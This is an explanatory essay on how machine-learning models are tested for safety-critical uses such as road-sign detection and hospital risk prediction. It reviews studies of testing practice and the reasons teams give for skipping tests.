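# Testing machine-learning models for safety-critical use, and why many companies do not

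## What testing means for a learned model, and when a use is safety-critical

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. To make one that recognises road signs, developers label the signs in thousands of photographs, then run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Testing a program means running it under controlled conditions and checking whether it does what it should. When lives depend on the program, as with an airliner's flight controls, engineers derive repeatable tests from written requirements and set the pass marks beforehand. This is systematic testing, and it produces evidence that an outside party can inspect. Developers commonly release a machine-learning model after measuring only one score, on data they kept out of its training.

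### How developers train and score a model

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as how large to make the model and when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the model is finished, then report the model's score on it. This is called held-out evaluation. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so only fresh examples show how well it is likely to do on future ones. The estimate holds as long as those future examples resemble the test set.

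An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, is a simple example. *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, by Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues, describes a developer who trains a classifier, measures its accuracy on held-out images and considers it fit for deployment if the accuracy is high enough. They accept that this figure is useful, but it does not show whether the classifier gives the same answer when a picture is brighter or slightly rotated, or whether small disturbances can cause a mistake. A tester could check the effect of brightness or rotation with a metamorphic test, which involves making a known change to the input and seeing whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

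### What one average leaves unchecked

An ordinary accuracy score weights every test image equally. If one image in a hundred shows a stop sign and the classifier gets half of those wrong, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Measurements on real signs show the same effect. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than 1.2 million sign images in 454 categories and scored 19 models on a held-out portion. They then scored the models on two difficult parts of it: categories with few examples, and signs so distant that they filled fewer than 30 by 30 pixels. Three of the models illustrate the range of results: ResNet50, a standard image network; MobileNetV3, a small one for devices with little computing power; and CLIP, a larger model that learned from pictures paired with text.

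| Test images | ResNet50 | MobileNetV3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| Categories with fewer than 40 test images | 83.8% | 80.9% | 92.9% |
| Signs below 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 87.9% | 93.1% |

ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 score almost the same on the full test set but differ by three points on rare signs. CLIP's score drops much less on rare signs, so a large drop is not inevitable, but CLIP needs roughly ten times as much computation per image as ResNet50.

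Lighting can affect a classifier's accuracy more than the rarity of a category does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that split the ten largest categories in a German sign collection into dark night-time images and bright daytime ones. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy when the images changed from night to day.

Testing on still images can also overstate how well a model will perform on video. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested detectors that find and name signs in street scenes. It scored them by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses signs or reports false ones. Three published detectors scored between 90.0% and 94.5% on a collection of still images from Indian roads, but only between 60.5% and 70.5% on the raw video from which curators had picked those images. The detector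 that did best on the stills was no longer the best on the video. The camera and routes were the same, but the curators had thrown out frames with severe glare or blur, so some of the drop comes from harder pictures. The paper's own detector scored 73.1% in busy city traffic, 61.2% in rain and 56.6% on unlit rural roads. Each of these figures comes from a single video, so the exact differences between conditions are uncertain.

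A score for the model alone also doesn't measure the rest of the system. When Mishra and colleagues ran their detector in a car for 55 minutes, it processed about 16 frames a second, compared with 32 when the same computer ran it on recorded video. They suspect that camera capture, data logging and changes in processor speed slowed it, but they haven't separated the effects. At its top speed of 71 km/h, the car travelled about four metres between detections. Software that resizes images before the model receives them, or interprets its output afterwards, can also have faults that don't show up in the model's accuracy figures.

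The surrounding system can also help. The detector in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and tracks each sign over successive frames. Its miss ratio was 0.52% in clear weather, 0.72% in fog and 0.27% in heavy snow. Those ratios are not comparable with mean average precision, but they are a reason not to judge a vehicle by the weakest result of one camera model. An assessor needs figures for both the model and the whole system in each condition.

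### When a use is safety-critical

A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, lists flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors among its examples. The committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting, which is never zero. Severity also determines the assurance level, a grade that sets how much evidence a developer must produce.

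Whether a model is safety-critical depends on its use, so the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* (2023), the industry analyst Colin Barnden recalls that while he was driving on a British motorway, his car's sign reader changed the displayed speed limit from 70 miles per hour to 5. The display was advisory and Barnden ignored it. A car that set its own speed from that reading might have braked hard in fast traffic.

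*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a road-sign detector in a self-driving car, where there is no driver to ignore its output. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the guide for BSI, the British standards body, to show how a specification for AI in road vehicles applies to one component. A camera supplies a stream of frames. Pre-processing software evens out the light and may reject a frame that is too dark or noisy, which can trigger a safe response by the vehicle. A component that watches for trouble in this way while the model is in use is called a runtime monitor. The detector then draws a box around each object it finds, and a classifier labels the contents, for example as "stop sign". A database combines these results with data from other sensors, and the decision software uses it to choose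 when to brake.

If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may fail to stop in time. Missing one frame matters little because the camera captures many frames of every sign, but if the detector misses too many, the car won't have enough road left to brake. If the detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, the car may stop unexpectedly, and a following driver may hit it or swerve suddenly to overtake. A sign's position also matters, because a car on the main carriageway may brake abruptly if it applies a sign meant for traffic leaving the motorway.

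### How engineers test safety-critical software

Safety engineers begin with harms like these and work back to the program. In a hazard analysis they list what could go wrong and what could cause it. They estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements that the design must meet. The requirements must also state the conditions in which they apply. For a car this is the operational design domain, which includes the types of road, light and weather in which the system is meant to work.

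Engineers often draw the process as a letter V. The left arm runs down from the system requirements to the design of each part, with the program code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of the individual parts, the parts in combination and the complete system. Each level of testing checks the requirements or design at the same height on the left. This V-model lets an engineer trace any hazard to a requirement and then to a test result. It also exposes mistakes early, when they are cheapest to correct.

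In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive a model's requirements from a hazard, using the example of a car that keeps itself in its lane. The hazard is drifting out of the lane. They require the whole system to keep the car within the safe part of the road, with a probability of failure below one in a hundred million per hour. From this they derive a limit for the perception software, whose estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. They then use that limit to set requirements on how many lane markings the model may miss and how many it may report falsely. The thresholds depend on assumptions about speed, lane width and how errors persist between frames. The engineers have written these assumptions down, so a reviewer can dispute each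 one.

The right arm of the V covers verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose. A detector that meets a specification written for German road signs passes verification but is unsuitable for a car that will drive in Britain, and validation should catch that problem. (The "validation set" in machine learning has a different purpose, which is to help choose among versions of a model.) Developers then set out the evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

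Held-out evaluation differs from this at nearly every step. Developers typically draw the test set from the same collection as the training set, so conditions missing from one tend to be missing from the other. In Hawkins's approach, people outside the development team build the verification data and add deliberately difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. An accuracy score also weights all errors equally, even when their consequences differ greatly. As Shahbeigi and colleagues point out, failing to detect a pedestrian may pose little risk if the person is on the pavement but can be catastrophic if they are in the car's path.

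### Why the V-model does not transfer directly to a learned model

The left arm of the V needs a specification, and a learned model has no complete one. In conventional design, each component has a written description of what it should do. For a learned component, the National Academies explain, a set of training examples replaces that description, and the examples cannot cover every possible input. Engineers can require a detector to find a certain share of stop signs, but they cannot define a stop sign in terms of pixels. The model may therefore learn a rule that nobody intended. The National Academies committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

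Reading a learned model's code does not show how the model will behave, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. For the same reason, structural coverage, an old measure of how thorough tests are, is much less useful for these models. It measures the share of a program's code, or of a network's units, that a set of tests exercises. A single image can run almost every line of a classifier's code while leaving nearly all of its possible behaviour untested.

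Tests also need a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output is right. For a payroll program, the tester can calculate the right answer. For an image, the oracle is usually a person who labels it, but people make mistakes, disagree about blurred or half-hidden signs, and cannot label everything a fleet of cars records. Some tasks have no single right answer. The difficulty of finding a reliable oracle is called the oracle problem. Without an oracle, a tester can still run a smoke test, which checks that the program does not crash, but a detector that labels every stop sign as a speed limit sign would pass it.

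Test results for one version of a learned model are weak evidence about the next. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary software can often work out which functions depend on it and retest those. Retraining can alter all of a model's internal numbers at once, so a version with better results in fog may have become worse at night. Cannavale and colleagues add that the same code and data can produce different models, because of chance differences in the starting values, the sampling of data and the hardware.

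Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes: training data that omits part of the operational design domain, simulated training data that differs from reality, and a change in how common different situations are. The last raises errors because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare situations for accuracy on common ones. Mishra and colleagues built a sign detector for cars that labelled 75% of signs correctly in city traffic but only 37% in a video with unfamiliar designs and sign types absent from its training. Accuracy does not always fall this much. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their models without images from the test region, ResNet50 still scored 95.1% on Belgian signs, though only 84.6% on Polish ones.

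Even without a shift, learned models make errors far more often than safety engineers are used to. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards allow for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because an error on one image does not necessarily cause a vehicle to fail. But the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to handle the model's remaining errors.

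The committee would keep the V-model but change its contents. Engineers would divide the operational design domain into scenarios, specify how much data each needs and how varied it must be, and have a separate team measure errors in each one. Mathematical proof can replace little of this work, since current methods cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Testing before release also cannot verify the assumption that the unfamiliar objects in the test data are representative of those the system will meet on the road.

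## How much testing companies do

Companies rarely publish the tests they run on their models, so researchers estimate how much testing they do by reading the test code in open-source projects or by asking people about their work. The results only partly support the claim that many companies release models without systematic testing. Most organisations that answer surveys check their models in some way, usually by measuring accuracy. Tests designed for learned models are much less common, and none of the studies measured how many companies test against written requirements.

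### Test code in open-source projects

Cannavale and colleagues made the most detailed count of test code. They began with 3,257 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept the 1,852 whose developers train models themselves. To exclude toy and abandoned projects, they narrowed these to the 398 with at least 100 stars (a sign of interest from other users), at least 100 recorded changes and at least one change since May 2020.

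They then looked for test files by giving each Python file with a test-like name or location a score from 0 to 9, based on its folder, its name, the libraries it used and words such as "accuracy" in its code. Of these files, 16,307 scored above zero and 5,429 scored at least 4. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read the 5,429 files and classified 2,018 as tests of machine learning. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned each of the 2,018 one main testing strategy.

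Smoke tests were the main strategy in 933 files, or 46.2%. Another 18.3% mainly checked outputs against a fixed rule or a stored reference result. Black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs without looking inside the model, accounted for 10.4%. Tests built on expert knowledge of the application, such as one that puts a self-driving car in a rare traffic situation, made up 8.6%. Metamorphic tests were the main strategy in 67 files (3.3%), and adversarial tests, which use inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, in one. No file mainly measured neuron coverage, the version of structural coverage that researchers devised for neural networks.

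Individual tests often check less than their names suggest. One of the metamorphic tests, from the language-processing library GluonNLP, feeds a model the same input in two different data layouts and checks that the results agree. This can catch a programming error, but it does not show whether the model understands a reworded sentence. A smoke test, however, can check slightly more than its name suggests. One in DeepChem, a chemistry library, trains a model on a small dataset and requires a high score on that same dataset. It would detect a model that could not learn at all, but not one that had only memorised its examples.

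All 2,018 files came from 146 of the 398 projects. Cannavale and colleagues do not separately explain why the other 252 supplied none. Some of those projects probably have no tests of their models, but the search could also have missed tests in other programming languages or in files with unusual names. The filters also lost some genuine tests. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, 42 of 48 genuine test files scored high enough to reach the language model, which accepted 34 of them. It also accepted 15 files that were not machine-learning tests, so some of the 146 projects may have no genuine ones. With errors in both directions, 252 is not a reliable count of untested projects.

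The strategy labels are also uncertain. When two of the researchers examined 35 files, their label matched the language model's in only 17. They regard the other 18 as reasonable differences of interpretation, because one file can use several strategies. For example, they classed a test that inspects a model's internal numbers as white-box testing, which relies on knowledge of a model's internals, while the language model labelled it a rule-based check. These disagreements make the exact percentages unreliable, especially for strategies that overlap, but they are unlikely to explain why smoke tests outnumber metamorphic tests by about 14 to 1. The language model was also instructed to choose the most specific label that fitted, so it should have labelled a metamorphic test as metamorphic even if it was also a black-box test.

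Other studies of open-source code found limited testing too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) reports that 68% of a sample of deep-learning projects had no unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Some of these projects belong to researchers, who may care more about results than about reusable software. A project without unit tests may still have evaluated its model on held-out data, so the figure does not mean that 68% of the models went unchecked. A project can also have many unit tests for its data-loading code and none for the model's answers.

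Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the tests in 11 projects themselves instead of labelling them automatically. They found tests for 17 properties, but developers frequently tested only 20% to 30% of these, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Checks for bias and fairness were rare, reaching 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. One common approach was to accept any result within a set distance of the expected value, because repeated runs of the same model can differ slightly. Eleven projects are too few to estimate how common each practice is elsewhere, but the narrow range of tests is consistent with the larger study.

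Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to how much companies test. Almost half of the 146 projects were general tools for data science and machine learning, which other developers use to build products. Their tests mostly need to show that the tool works, and a company using the tool would have to test its own model separately. Companies can also publish code while keeping their test data and results private. Cannavale and colleagues caution that private companies in safety-critical fields often test more rigorously than the sample suggests. Only one of the 146 projects concerned autonomous driving, and about five concerned medical imaging.

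### What practitioners say they do

In the second part of their study, Cannavale and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and got very different results. Most said they used even the advanced methods at least once a month.

| Technique | Test files in which it was the main strategy | Practitioners who reported using it at least monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke testing | 46.2% | 84% |
| Black-box testing | 10.4% | 84% |
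| Metamorphic testing | 3.3% | 75% |
| Adversarial testing | under 0.1% | 59% |

Part of the difference arises because the survey counts users of each method, not test files. A developer who writes one metamorphic test a month and dozens of smoke tests counts as a user of both methods, but almost all of that developer's files would be smoke tests. Many of the people who reported metamorphic testing said they did it only rarely or sometimes.

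The choice of respondents also raised the figures. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 301 people in their breakdown, they screened out 170 for lacking experience of machine learning or knowledge of how to test it, then discarded 31 more for failing attention checks or giving incomplete or inconsistent answers. Of the remaining 100, 90 wrote tests every week and 30 worked as software testers or quality engineers. Their answers cannot show what share of developers skip testing, because the researchers had excluded people who did not know how to do it, though the group was a sensible one to ask about the difficulties of testing.

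Respondents may also have used the terms loosely. The questionnaire briefly described each technique, but the researchers deliberately defined testing broadly enough to include evaluating a model and checking its data. Nobody inspected the respondents' code to see whether a "metamorphic test" met the definition. However, 64 of the 100 worked in industry, where tests may be more thorough and less visible than on GitHub. Some of the gap between the two columns could therefore be real, but the study cannot separate that part from the effects of selection and self-reporting.

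The study's test files and survey agree more closely on specialised testing tools. The researchers found no use of Giskard or Deepchecks, two tools made for testing models, in any of the test files. In the survey, only 33% of practitioners had heard of Giskard, and about half of those had never used it. Developers can write advanced tests without such tools, as the GluonNLP developers did with general-purpose software, and 40% of the practitioners said they preferred custom checks. Still, the low use of specialised tools makes it less likely that the search missed a large amount of specialised testing.

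Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, collected 87 survey responses about how companies test these systems and interviewed seven senior practitioners at well-known IT companies. The teams they studied judged test results mainly by numerical measures of performance, supplemented by their own experience. The teams reported two main problems when running tests. The parts of a machine-learning system depend on each other, which makes it hard to test one part separately, and a new version of a model can perform worse than the old one. Li and colleagues do not estimate how many models companies release untested.

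### A survey of large US companies

HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* (QE means quality engineering) gives more recent company figures. HFS Research, an analyst firm, and QualiZeal, which sells software testing services, surveyed 101 quality and technology leaders at US enterprises. The published charts are dated June 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reported the results on 11 November.

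Only 15% of the respondents said their company had a distinct approach built for testing AI. Another 36% had made minor changes to their existing methods, and 16% used those methods unchanged. The remaining 34% agreed that AI needed a different approach but had not put one into practice. Many companies without a distinct approach still did some testing. When HFS Research asked about specific methods, 73% said developers or quality engineers reviewed samples of the output by hand, and 61% had adapted their existing automated tests. Only 3% said they did not validate the behaviour of AI in live use.

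In live systems, 88% of the companies measured accuracy, by far the most common measurement, while 52% measured reliability across varied inputs and 46% measured safety and resistance to adversarial inputs. About a quarter ran adversarial tests, but only ad hoc. Thirty-one percent were using a formal framework to validate AI. At 29% of the companies, several teams shared responsibility for quality without a single owner, and 8% said nobody was clearly accountable for it.

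These figures warrant caution because QualiZeal stands to gain if companies conclude that their testing is inadequate, and HFS Research advises companies that lack the resources to close the gap or outsource the work. "Purpose-built" is also vague, since a company could thoroughly adapt its older methods and still not choose that answer. The sample is small. Even if HFS Research had chosen the 101 respondents at random, a 15% result would be compatible with a true figure from about 9% to 23%.

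The HFS Research survey also mainly covered AI in general business use rather than products like the road-sign detector. This included generative AI, which produces text or images, and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. HFS Research did not publish separate results for safety-critical products. The survey is reasonable evidence that large companies measure accuracy more often than they examine other properties, but weak evidence about how makers of cars or medical devices test their models.

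### Local checks in US hospitals

Hospitals provide much better data about a safety-critical setting. Many use models that estimate a patient's risk of becoming seriously ill or returning to hospital after discharge. A model that performed well on its developer's data may do worse on a particular hospital's patients, which is an example of distribution shift. A hospital can check for this by testing the model on its own records.

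*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes how Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota analyzed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models' accuracy and 44% had checked for bias, that is, whether a model works less well for some groups of patients.

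The other hospitals may still have made some checks. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same national survey and separated hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few.

| Check | Year | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|---|
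| Accuracy | 2023 | 63% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 2024 | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 2023 | 44% | 29% |
| Bias | 2024 | 57% | 17% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 2024 | 58% | 20% |

Nong's figures of 61% and 44% probably leave out hospitals that checked only a few of their models, because they are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most. If those hospitals are included, about 80% made at least some accuracy checks in 2023 and 82% in 2024. The main change between the two years was that more hospitals extended their checks to most of their models.

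In 2024, only about 3% of hospitals reported that no one had evaluated their models for accuracy, while 15% did not know. Another question asked about monitoring after the models were introduced, and 18% did not know whether anyone had done it. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, so the "don't know" answers suggest poor record-keeping or unclear responsibility, even where someone had done the work.

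*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports how often hospitals combined the three checks. In 2024, 46.7% of the hospitals using predictive models did all three for most or all of their models. Another 32.6% did none of the checks for most or all of their models, although some of these hospitals may have checked a few. These rates are slightly lower than those in the table, possibly because the study also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic patient record.

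McDill reports that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that used models from outside developers. This is worrying because a small rural hospital that buys a ready-made model may have patients quite unlike those in the training data. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were also more likely to report local checks than those that used them for billing or for follow-up care after discharge, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

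These rates are limited evidence of systematic testing. About half of the hospitals sent the 2024 survey did not respond. The researchers weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, location and ownership, but non-respondents may still test less. A hospital could also report an accuracy check after calculating one average score, without having decided what score would be too low. The survey questions were about checks on the hospital's own data, so a hospital that made none may still have been using a model that its supplier had tested.

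The figures are also for 2024, and hospitals have adopted much more AI since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. More than half used AI to help interpret medical images, and 41% used it to recommend treatments. Hospitals therefore have more models to check, and the 2024 rates may not apply to the newer ones.

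### No tests, no dedicated tests, and tests without requirements

People who say that companies do not test their models may mean several things. For a company that sells a road-sign detector, having no tests means that nobody checked the detector's answers before release. If it has no dedicated tests, the company has measured average accuracy and confirmed that the software runs, but has not examined how fog, distance or small changes to an image affect the results. If it has tests without requirements, it may have examined all these effects but never decided how many missed stop signs would be too many. Its engineers can report the results but have no agreed basis for rejecting the detector.

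Few organisations that answer surveys seem to do no testing at all. About 3% of US hospitals with predictive models reported no accuracy checks, and 3% of the companies in the HFS survey did not validate AI in live use. Organisations that test nothing may be less willing to take part, so the true figures could be higher. Open-source projects lack tests much more often, but many of them are research software or tools that nobody has released as a finished product.

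The evidence for a lack of dedicated tests is stronger, because several different methods gave similar results. Smoke tests are the largest category in the repositories, the practitioners whom Li and colleagues interviewed and surveyed rely mainly on performance measures, and far more companies measure accuracy than reliability across varied inputs. Each source has different weaknesses. The main evidence against this conclusion is the Cannavale survey, which found high use of advanced methods, but the researchers had selected its respondents for their knowledge of testing.

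None of these studies measures how often companies test without requirements. Some of the rule-based checks in open-source code only compare a new result with a stored one, not with a specification. Cannavale and colleagues describe a language project whose test runs a whole script and passes if the output closely matches a saved file. Such a test detects unexpected changes, but if the saved output was wrong, the test still passes when the script repeats the mistake. In the HFS survey, some of the 31% of companies with a formal validation framework might trace each test to a requirement, but the question did not cover this.

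Among safety-critical organisations, these studies give national rates only for hospitals, which often buy their models. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI had models from the supplier of their patient-record software. The hospitals' answers therefore show how often buyers check models, but not what testing suppliers did before selling them. Regulation gives carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and makers of medical devices reasons to test more than the average software developer, but it does not show how much they test. To find out, researchers would need a representative sample of models in safety-critical products, with access to the written requirements, pass marks and test results for each one.

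## The reasons teams give for not testing

Researchers have mostly asked practitioners what makes machine-learning models hard to test, and rarely why they left out a particular test. In a survey by Cannavale and colleagues, 78% agreed that exhaustive testing takes a lot of computing, and 77% agreed that clear test oracles are lacking. Yet nine in ten of the same people wrote tests every week, so most of them had at least partly overcome these obstacles.

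*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the widest collection of such obstacles. The researchers gathered 50 papers based on interviews or surveys of practitioners, from a search covering 2010 to 2022, and counted how many reported each difficulty. The papers covered more than 4,758 practitioners in total, though some may have taken part in more than one study.

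| Difficulty | Papers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to test because they have no specification | 19 |
| Teams lack tools and technical support for developing models | 19 |
| Problem statements are too vague to turn into performance measures | 17 |
| No standard method exists for assessing fairness, security or safety | 9 |
| Teams often neglect tests of the whole system | 8 |
| Organisations lack incentives, resources or training for qualities such as safety | 8 |
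| Live data differ from training data, and teams lack support for detecting it | 7 |
| Budgets and other resources are too small | 6 |
| Teams often do not test or monitor models in live use | 5 |

A paper based on ten interviews counts as much here as a survey of a thousand people. A low count also doesn't show that a difficulty is rare, because a paper about fairness, for example, may not have included questions about budgets.

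### No specification to test against

The practitioners in these papers accepted that a model would make mistakes, but they struggled to say how many mistakes, or what kinds, would be unacceptable. Some projects had begun as explorations without a clear business goal, so teams had no basis for setting a pass mark. Some customers, however, demanded a model that never raised a false alarm.

Engineers can test a stop-sign detector even though nobody will ever be able to define a stop sign in pixels. They can require the detector to recognise a sign early enough for the car to brake, and list the kinds of weather and road in which it must do so. Shahbeigi and colleagues derived limits of this kind for lane keeping. Testers can measure a model against such a limit even if a reviewer disputes it.

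The lack of a pass mark is a reason to postpone the release of a safety-critical model. A company that sells a stop-sign detector without setting a pass mark is in effect accepting however many signs it misses.

### No way to know the right answer

The missing oracle is a more serious problem for some models than for others. A model that summarises documents is hard to check because a document can have many acceptable summaries, and reviewers may disagree about which are good. A model that recognises road signs is easier to check because a person can usually read the sign, if necessary in a frame taken closer to it. A hospital can check a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate by comparing last year's predictions with what happened to the patients.

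A team that reports held-out accuracy already has the correct answers for part of its data, because it needed labels to calculate the score. It can use the same labels to score the detector separately at night, in fog and at long range, if it knows the conditions in which each picture was taken. For unlabelled pictures, it can use metamorphic tests. In Cannavale's survey, 41% of respondents agreed that the relations for these tests were hard to define, the lowest agreement for any of the eight difficulties listed.

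Random variation makes it harder to say what the right result is, and 59% of the respondents considered it a challenge. The variation mainly affects training. Once a team has chosen a trained detector for release, the detector will normally give the same answer for the same picture, so testers can repeat a test and get the same result. They will need to test again after retraining.

The team will still be unable to judge some outputs. For those, it has no evidence that the model is safe, so the lack of an oracle is a reason not to use the model where a wrong output could injure someone.

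### The cost of computing and staff time

The statement that 78% of respondents agreed with was about exhaustive testing. Nobody can test even ordinary software on every possible input, so the figure is weak evidence about whether teams can afford a planned selection of tests. One respondent also mentioned the burden on developers, who spend hours designing, building and evaluating the tests.

By a rough calculation, testing the sign detector would take far more staff time than computing time. The detector that Mishra and colleagues built processed 32 frames of recorded video a second, so it would process a million frames in under nine hours. A person who took ten seconds to label each frame would need nearly 2,800 hours. Computing becomes a larger share of the cost when a test requires retraining the model or simulating traffic.

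In *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects*, Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2025) asked 155 practitioners from 47 projects about continuous integration, in which developers merge their changes at least daily and software automatically builds and tests the result. Three-quarters expected the build and tests to take longer in machine-learning projects than in others, partly because of model training and large datasets, and 69% considered it important to keep them short. Respondents named limited computing power, complicated tests, dependence on data and random variation as barriers to testing. Even so, 63% wanted tests to exercise 70% to 100% of the code, and another 20% accepted 50% to 70%. Code coverage is a poor measure of how well a learned model has been tested, but these answers show that most respondents still thought testing was worth doing. Bernardo and colleagues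 suggest prioritizing some tests. A team could run a small set after every change and keep the slow ones for versions it intends to release.

Hiring specialists can cost far more. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why they did not defend their models against adversarial inputs. One, who worked on military data, said an adequate defence would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. This was one person's guess, and it covers building the defences as well as testing them, but a small company could not pay anything close to it.

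Cost can justify less testing only if the company also claims less about what the model can do. A carmaker that cannot afford to collect pictures of road signs in snow can restrict its sign detector to roads and seasons without snow, or use it only to advise the driver. If it sells the car for use in snow anyway, it saves money by shifting the risk to people on the road, who had no say in the decision.

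### Tools that do not fit the workflow

Cannavale and colleagues surveyed people about why they rarely or never used specialised testing tools, not why they did not test. Respondents could give more than one reason. The most common, at 40%, was a preference for custom checks with tools they already had. Another 36% said the specialised tools fitted poorly with their software or way of working, 34% cited a lack of organisational support, 30% found the tools too costly to integrate, and 18% knew of no suitable ones.

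These answers explain why people avoid the tools, not why they avoid testing. The most common answer implies that the respondent does test. One respondent wrote that their team had built its own tools to avoid depending on outside software it could not control, a sensible concern for a product that must stay in service for years.

*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) offers slightly more direct evidence from a survey of 30 practitioners, who were asked to choose the five main challenges of integrating models into software. Ten chose the inapplicability of current testing and debugging tools to machine-learning components, and nine chose uncertainty about how to test them. The sample is small, and the paper promotes its own safety protocol, but the second answer suggests that some practitioners lack a method as well as a convenient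 tool.

Neither answer would excuse the maker of a sign detector from testing it. Its engineers can write a script that brightens each picture and compares the results, using the general-purpose software they already know. However, Cannavale and colleagues point out that home-made tests make quality depend on the expertise of individuals. A safety-critical team that writes its own tests would have to document them well enough for an outsider to repeat them, and check the test scripts for errors that could let a faulty model pass.

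In the survey, 34% mentioned organisational support. A company that provides no policy or approval for a testing tool may not provide time for testing either, but the question was only about tools, so the survey cannot confirm this.

### Pressure to ship and rewards for speed

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models in live products. One, who managed engineers at a large company developing autonomous vehicles, said the rate of experimentation mattered most in developing models and spoke of "scary high experimentation velocity". Another, at a cloud computing company, had once heard many complaints that model developers ignored good software practice, but had come to think they did so because it conflicted with quick exploration, not out of laziness.

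Fast experiments on a developer's computer cannot injure anyone, but it is dangerous to use the same measure of speed to decide when a model goes into a car. Shankar and colleagues found that organizations building autonomous vehicles and other high-stakes products had set up separate teams to manage evaluation, which lets developers work quickly without approving their own models.

Other companies leave the trade-off to people with little time. An engineer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed said projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", with no time or energy left for security. An analyst who built financial models said a bank would not give up any accuracy for protection against attacks. According to the eight papers on missing incentives in the review by Nahar and colleagues, organisations often disregard safety, security and privacy because of the cost of development.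 The benefit of a release is visible within weeks, but nobody is likely to get credit for an accident that a test prevented.

A respectable argument for releasing a self-driving car quickly is that, if it would have fewer accidents than human drivers, every month of delay leaves people to die in crashes it would have avoided. The company needs tests to find out whether the car is safer, so this argument could support releasing a well-tested car with known faults, but not an untested one.

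### Unclear ownership

A model often passes from the data scientists who train it to engineers who build it into a product. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Mailach and Siegmund analysed 73 recorded talks and conversations from 2020 to 2022, mostly with managers and technical leaders, and found recurring problems at this handover. Data scientists worked like researchers and often did not test what they produced. Many did not know standard engineering practices. The engineers who received the model lacked the data-science skills to examine it and treated it as a black box.

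Each side can therefore assume that the other has done the testing. The data scientists might measure the sign detector's accuracy on neatly prepared pictures, while the engineers check that the software returns an answer quickly. Neither group would notice that the car's software shrinks each picture so much that distant signs become unreadable.

One speaker described a company that added to the confusion by hiring more data scientists for every problem, even when the work needed engineers, because the job title had "data" in it. In larger organisations, it was also unclear who was responsible for data, and a team might change how it calculated a figure without knowing that another team's model depended on it.

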